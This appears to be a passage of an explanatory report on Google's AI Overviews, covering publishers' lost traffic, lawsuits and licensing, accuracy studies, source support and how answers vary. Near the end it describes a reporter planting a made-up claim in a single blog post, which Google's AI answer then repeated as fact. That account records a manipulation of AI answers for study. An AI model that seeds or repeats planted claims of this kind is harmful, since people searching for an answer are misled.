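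Google was harder to block. In 2025, a publisher could keep its work out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search entirely, Klaudia Jaźwińska of Columbia University told Michigan Public. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority then proposed giving publishers more control over whether overviews use their content. Google said it would test new controls in the UK before releasing them globally, according to Stronach's *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%*. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer and co-founder of the Movement for an Open Web, called the rules only a first step because they give publishers no way to get paid.

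Opting out alone also does little for a publisher. Google can still write the overview from other sites and place it above the publisher's link. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews received only about 8% of all clicks, so a publisher doesn't gain much by staying in either. If every good source on a subject withdrew together, Google would lack good material for its overviews, but each source would be tempted to return for the few clicks available.

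### Lawsuits and licences

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. In the United States, Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, and the education company Chegg have sued Google over AI Overviews. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft. In May 2026, *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* described the lawsuits between content platforms and AI companies as ongoing. Reddit's shareholders have also sued Reddit over concerns that AI Overviews were taking its traffic.

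The traffic studies could matter in these cases because copyright law considers whether a new use replaces the original in the market, and the experiment shows that overviews replace some visits. The experiment doesn't show that an overview copies protected expression or that Google has broken competition law, and Agarwal and Sen say their results don't settle either question.

Licensing has brought publishers money sooner. Communications of the ACM lists agreements between OpenAI and publishers including The Atlantic, The Washington Post and Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.). The New York Times licensed its work to Amazon while it was suing OpenAI.

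People Inc. shows how this can work for a large company. In November 2026, Rijo (2026) reported in *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* that the company's core web sessions fell 26% and its digital advertising fell 8%, but its licensing revenue rose 49% to $52.7 million. That is an increase of about $17 million, though licensing revenue can include deals unrelated to AI. Reddit's income has also held up. Its advertising revenue rose 54% to $847 million in the third quarter of 2026, although its search referrals fell by more than 1 million a week in October, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m* (Rijo, 2026).

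Smaller publishers have less to bargain with, and an AI company can usually do without any one of them. A licence also doesn't bring a publisher new readers. One person interviewed for a Columbia Journalism Review report asked where people would find news if both social media and search stopped sending them to publishers.

### The web that the answers draw on

Harming publishers could eventually harm generative search too, because a language model can summarize a news story only after somebody has reported it. If AI answers take away the visits that fund reporting, there will be less new material to retrieve, and the answers will get worse. No single AI company can prevent this by paying for the articles it uses, because its competitors would benefit from the same reporting without paying.

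The argument also applies to volunteers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that people contribute more to Wikipedia when they have a larger audience. They also cite studies that found less participation on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, after ChatGPT's release. The Week's *Is AI killing the internet?* quotes Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, as saying that AI is "basically choking off traffic to most content sites". But a programmer who gets a good answer from ChatGPT has also saved time, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan don't claim that people are worse off overall.

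The evidence that AI has led news publishers to produce less is weaker. Zhao and Berman found that the share of publishers' job postings for editorial and content work rose after ChatGPT appeared. Publishers also added interactive features and images, which chatbots cannot easily reproduce, instead of publishing more text. But the main part of the study ends in May 2024, just as AI Overviews arrived, so it can't rule out later cuts such as those at Business Insider.

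Losing some of these pages would matter little, since many sites mainly repeat simple facts that dozens of others already provide. The Forbes exclusive is different because somebody had to find the story. Any remedy that relies on traffic would need to keep people visiting the sites that do original reporting.

Agarwal and Sen suggest making source links more prominent and experimenting with the layout of the page. In their data, when the overview was at the top of the page, people clicked outside links 0.32 times per search, compared with 0.60 when the extension hid it. When the overview was lower down, hiding it made no difference. Moving the top overviews down might therefore restore some of the lost clicks, though perhaps not all, because Google tends to put overviews lower for different kinds of searches. Google could easily test this.

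## Whether AI answers can be relied on

The accuracy of AI answers matters more when people open the sources less often. Honan worries that language models present falsehoods as fact, that they can give different people different answers to the same question, and that nobody can say exactly why a model used one source rather than another.

### Honan's own tests

Honan asked Google when MIT Technology Review went online. The AI Overview gave the date as late 2022, which was wrong by many years. The model had found a real story about the magazine's newsletters and misread it.

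Honan tried a prototype of ChatGPT search on a story he had written for Wired about being hacked. The prototype described the story but linked to a rewrite in The Verge. A reader could have learned the right facts without finding out where they were first published.

Honan worries more about nearly correct answers like these than about the notorious ones from May 2024, when AI Overviews advised people to eat rocks. Almost anyone can see that eating rocks is a bad idea, but someone who doesn't know the magazine has no reason to doubt a plausible date. He is right that plausible errors are harder to catch, but they aren't always worse, since a wrong launch date rarely hurts anybody.

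### Google's defence

Google explained the rocks answer soon afterwards. Almost nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat, and hardly any web pages discussed it seriously, a gap Google calls a "data void". One page that mentioned it was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. A similar answer, which suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, came from a discussion forum. Google said it had made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on forum posts that might mislead people.

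Google's main safeguard is to check the claims in an AI overview against its search results, which its ranking systems are supposed to fill with reliable pages. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the company applies a stricter standard to questions about health and money. It also tries to avoid showing overviews for highly sensitive or dangerous topics and for "data voids", where little reliable information is available.

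Corroboration might not have prevented Honan's 2022 error, because the newsletter story was genuine and the model misunderstood it. Google also pays human raters to judge samples of its answers. Their ratings help improve the system but don't correct individual overviews. Pandu Nayak admitted to Honan that raters can overlook a hallucination because it reads naturally, and Honan expects readers to miss such errors too.

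Sundar Pichai put the factuality of Google's answers at "99-point-few-nines". Google doesn't seem to have published a test behind that figure. In 2024 it reported that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million of the queries where they appeared, but those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so an overview that gave a wrong date would not break them. Google also said that year that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but gave no accuracy figure for either.

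### How often the answers are wrong

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure the accuracy of AI Overviews. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers that OpenAI wrote for testing language models. Its software entered each question into Google and saved the overview's text and the passages it linked to. Oumi then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to assess whether the overview had answered correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to assess whether the cited passages supported each statement. People checked a small sample of the models' assessments.

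Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI overviews twice, before and after Google upgraded the model behind them. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, gives results for 4,326 searches in each round.

| | Gemini 2, October 2025 | Gemini 3, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Errors per 1,000 answers | 150 | 90 |
| Correct answers that the cited pages did not fully support | 37% | 56% |

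A system that is 90% accurate makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers. At 99.9% accuracy, a lenient reading of Pichai's phrase, it makes one error.

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It said that SimpleQA's questions are unlike real searches and that some of its reference answers are wrong. Google prefers a smaller version whose answers it has checked, but Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3 percentage points of each other.

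The objection about real searches is stronger. As The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains, OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had already failed, so it should produce more errors than everyday use does. But for Pichai's figure of 99.9% accuracy to be right, questions this hard could make up only about 1.1% of the total ($0.001 / 0.09$), even if overviews never made a mistake on anything easier. Since they do make mistakes on easier questions, his figure is very hard to believe.

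The same objection applies to the most alarming error counts in the press. The Times reported tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on Google's 5 trillion searches a year. Chandler (2026) assumed in *Google AI Overviews* that only half of searches show an overview and still got 616 million errors a day. Both estimates apply an error rate measured on deliberately difficult questions to searches that are mostly easier.

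Google's models have also improved since February. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate on an outside index was 38 percentage points lower than its predecessor's, though the index doesn't test AI Overviews.

### Whether the sources support the answers

Gemini 3 gave more correct answers than Gemini 2, but they were harder to confirm. The cited passages fully supported the overview, and the overview was correct, in 39% of Gemini 3's cases. This standard is strict, because an overview that answers the question correctly still fails if it adds one unsupported detail.

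Some of the errors resemble Honan's. When Oumi asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organization's list of inductees, which includes him, but said there was no record of his induction. Another overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three pages that overview cited, one gave no date, one was inexact, and the third, a Wikipedia article, gave both years.

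Oumi found that a third of all claims lacked support, but that share is probably too high. It compared each overview only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, and the model may have used other parts of those pages.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, compared claims with the full text of the cited pages and found a much lower rate. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a language model to break the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and check each one. They found no support for 11.0%:

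- 7.0% of claims did not appear in any cited page that the researchers could read.
- 2.7% contradicted a cited page.
- 1.4% concerned a point on which the cited pages disagreed.

Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. But the researchers couldn't read cited posts on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also failed the check only because the source pages had changed before the software read them.

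Even a low rate of unsupported claims affects many overviews, because each overview contains about 13 claims on average. Xu and colleagues found that only 41.9% of the overviews they checked had support for every claim. Health overviews did best, with 94.8% of claims supported, which fits Google's promise of a higher standard for health.

A claim can be true without support from the cited page, or false despite it if the page is wrong, so the quality of the sources also matters. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using published credibility ratings. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for everything on the first page of ordinary results, where half the links led to social media and other user-written sites. The top ordinary result scored 0.78, slightly above the 0.74 for the overview's sources, so someone who opens only the top link would not get more credible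 sources from the overview. Aral and colleagues, using a coarser rating system, had found that overviews cited less credible sites than ordinary search did.

Whether Google keeps its promise to avoid sensitive topics depends heavily on how people phrase a search. In Xu and colleagues' data, only 7.5% of trending political searches produced an overview. But when Grossman, Smith and colleagues asked what each member of Congress and each recent runner-up was known for, in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), they got an overview 93.8% of the time. When they asked debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming, a third of the overviews opened by taking a side.

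The safeguards can also fail on breaking news. Hours before Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua were due to box, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won. The overview named Paul and cited several sources, but the claim appeared in only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

### Whether everyone gets the same answer

Honan's worry about the canonical answer is that two people who ask the same question may come away believing different things. Grossman and colleagues tested part of this by running 100 searches twice at the same moment, from the same place and on the same type of device. They compared the two sets of sources, $A$ and $B$, with a measure called Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of sources in both sets by the number in either:

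$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average score for overlap in sources between two searches was 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.78 for ordinary results. If each search listed ten sources, the two lists would share about eight in AI Overviews and nearly nine in ordinary results. When one search was on a phone and the other on a desktop computer, the scores fell to 0.55 and 0.69.

Small changes in wording, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark, had a larger effect. On a second scale that gives more weight to the top sources, similarity between overviews fell from 0.69 for identical searches to 0.49 for reworded ones, while similarity between ordinary results fell only from 0.86 to 0.74. The text of the overview tended to change more when its sources changed more.

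Answers that draw on different sources can still state the same fact, so these scores don't measure how often the answers contradict each other. However, the Star reports that running the same search twice, seconds apart, may produce one accurate answer and one inaccurate one.

Recommendations vary much more. Rand Fishkin and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai had 600 volunteers run 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI, for a total of nearly 3,000 runs. According to Search Engine Land, the chance of getting the same list of brands or products twice was under 1 in 100. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that how often a brand appeared was steadier than its position in the list. A shopper who asks only once can't tell which brands would appear again.

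In May 2026, Nilay Patel interviewed Pichai and showed him a live search for the best Chromebook. The AI overview confidently recommended one, but the Reddit and New York Times results below it each gave a different answer. According to Search Engine Journal, Pichai conceded that the overview was "more opinionated than it should be". He also suggested that Google might have personalized it for Patel.

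Honan's term "canonical" fits this case badly because there was never a single best Chromebook. The overview was at fault for hiding a disagreement that was obvious in the ordinary results. His worry applies better to questions that have one right answer, where one person might get a random error and the next might not.

### Choosing sources, and planting them

An overview's sources also differ from the ordinary results for the same search. Grossman and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.18, which is equivalent to two lists of ten sharing about three sources. Query fan-out probably explains some of the difference.

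Websites can block Google-Extended, a crawler setting, to keep their pages out of Gemini's training and its cited sources. Google says that this has no effect on AI Overviews, but Grossman and colleagues found that overviews cited the blocking sites less often than ordinary search did, even after accounting for the sites' popularity and subject. They could not determine why. Google has never published its full ranking formula for ordinary search either, but those results at least let readers see the pages ranked second and third. Honan's prototype, by contrast, did not show that it had passed over Wired.

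People can influence an answer without knowing how the model arrives at it. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC reporter Thomas Germain says he had received a tip that a single blog post could be enough. He published one on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, ranking himself first for a win at a South Dakota championship that he had made up. A day later, Google's AI answer put him first and cited the win.

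Google said that most such examples involve searches nobody would really do, which is true of this one. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that search interest in the topic was flat, which made it easy to dominate. Germain would presumably have struggled to do the same for "best laptop", where thousands of pages compete. But he had created the kind of data void Google had promised to guard against. A small company or an obscure medical product could be just as easy to promote, and the people searching for it would really want an answer.

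### The reply that ordinary search was never reliable

Ordinary search has always made errors and given varying results too. No language model wrote the snippet about Kannada, for example. Google admits that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", but ordinary results also change with the wording. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's ordinary results had less in common with Bing's than with Google's AI Overviews, so people using different search engines were already reading different pages.

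The Decoder makes the related criticism that the Oumi study never tested whether people would have found better answers through links. A person who opens one bad website can easily do worse than 91% accuracy. The evidence against Pichai's claim is therefore much stronger than the evidence that overviews leave people worse informed.

Links have an advantage when an answer is wrong, because the next result may contradict it. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview stated that there were no credible reports of his death, but a Daily Mail headline directly underneath referred to the mystery of how Hogan died.
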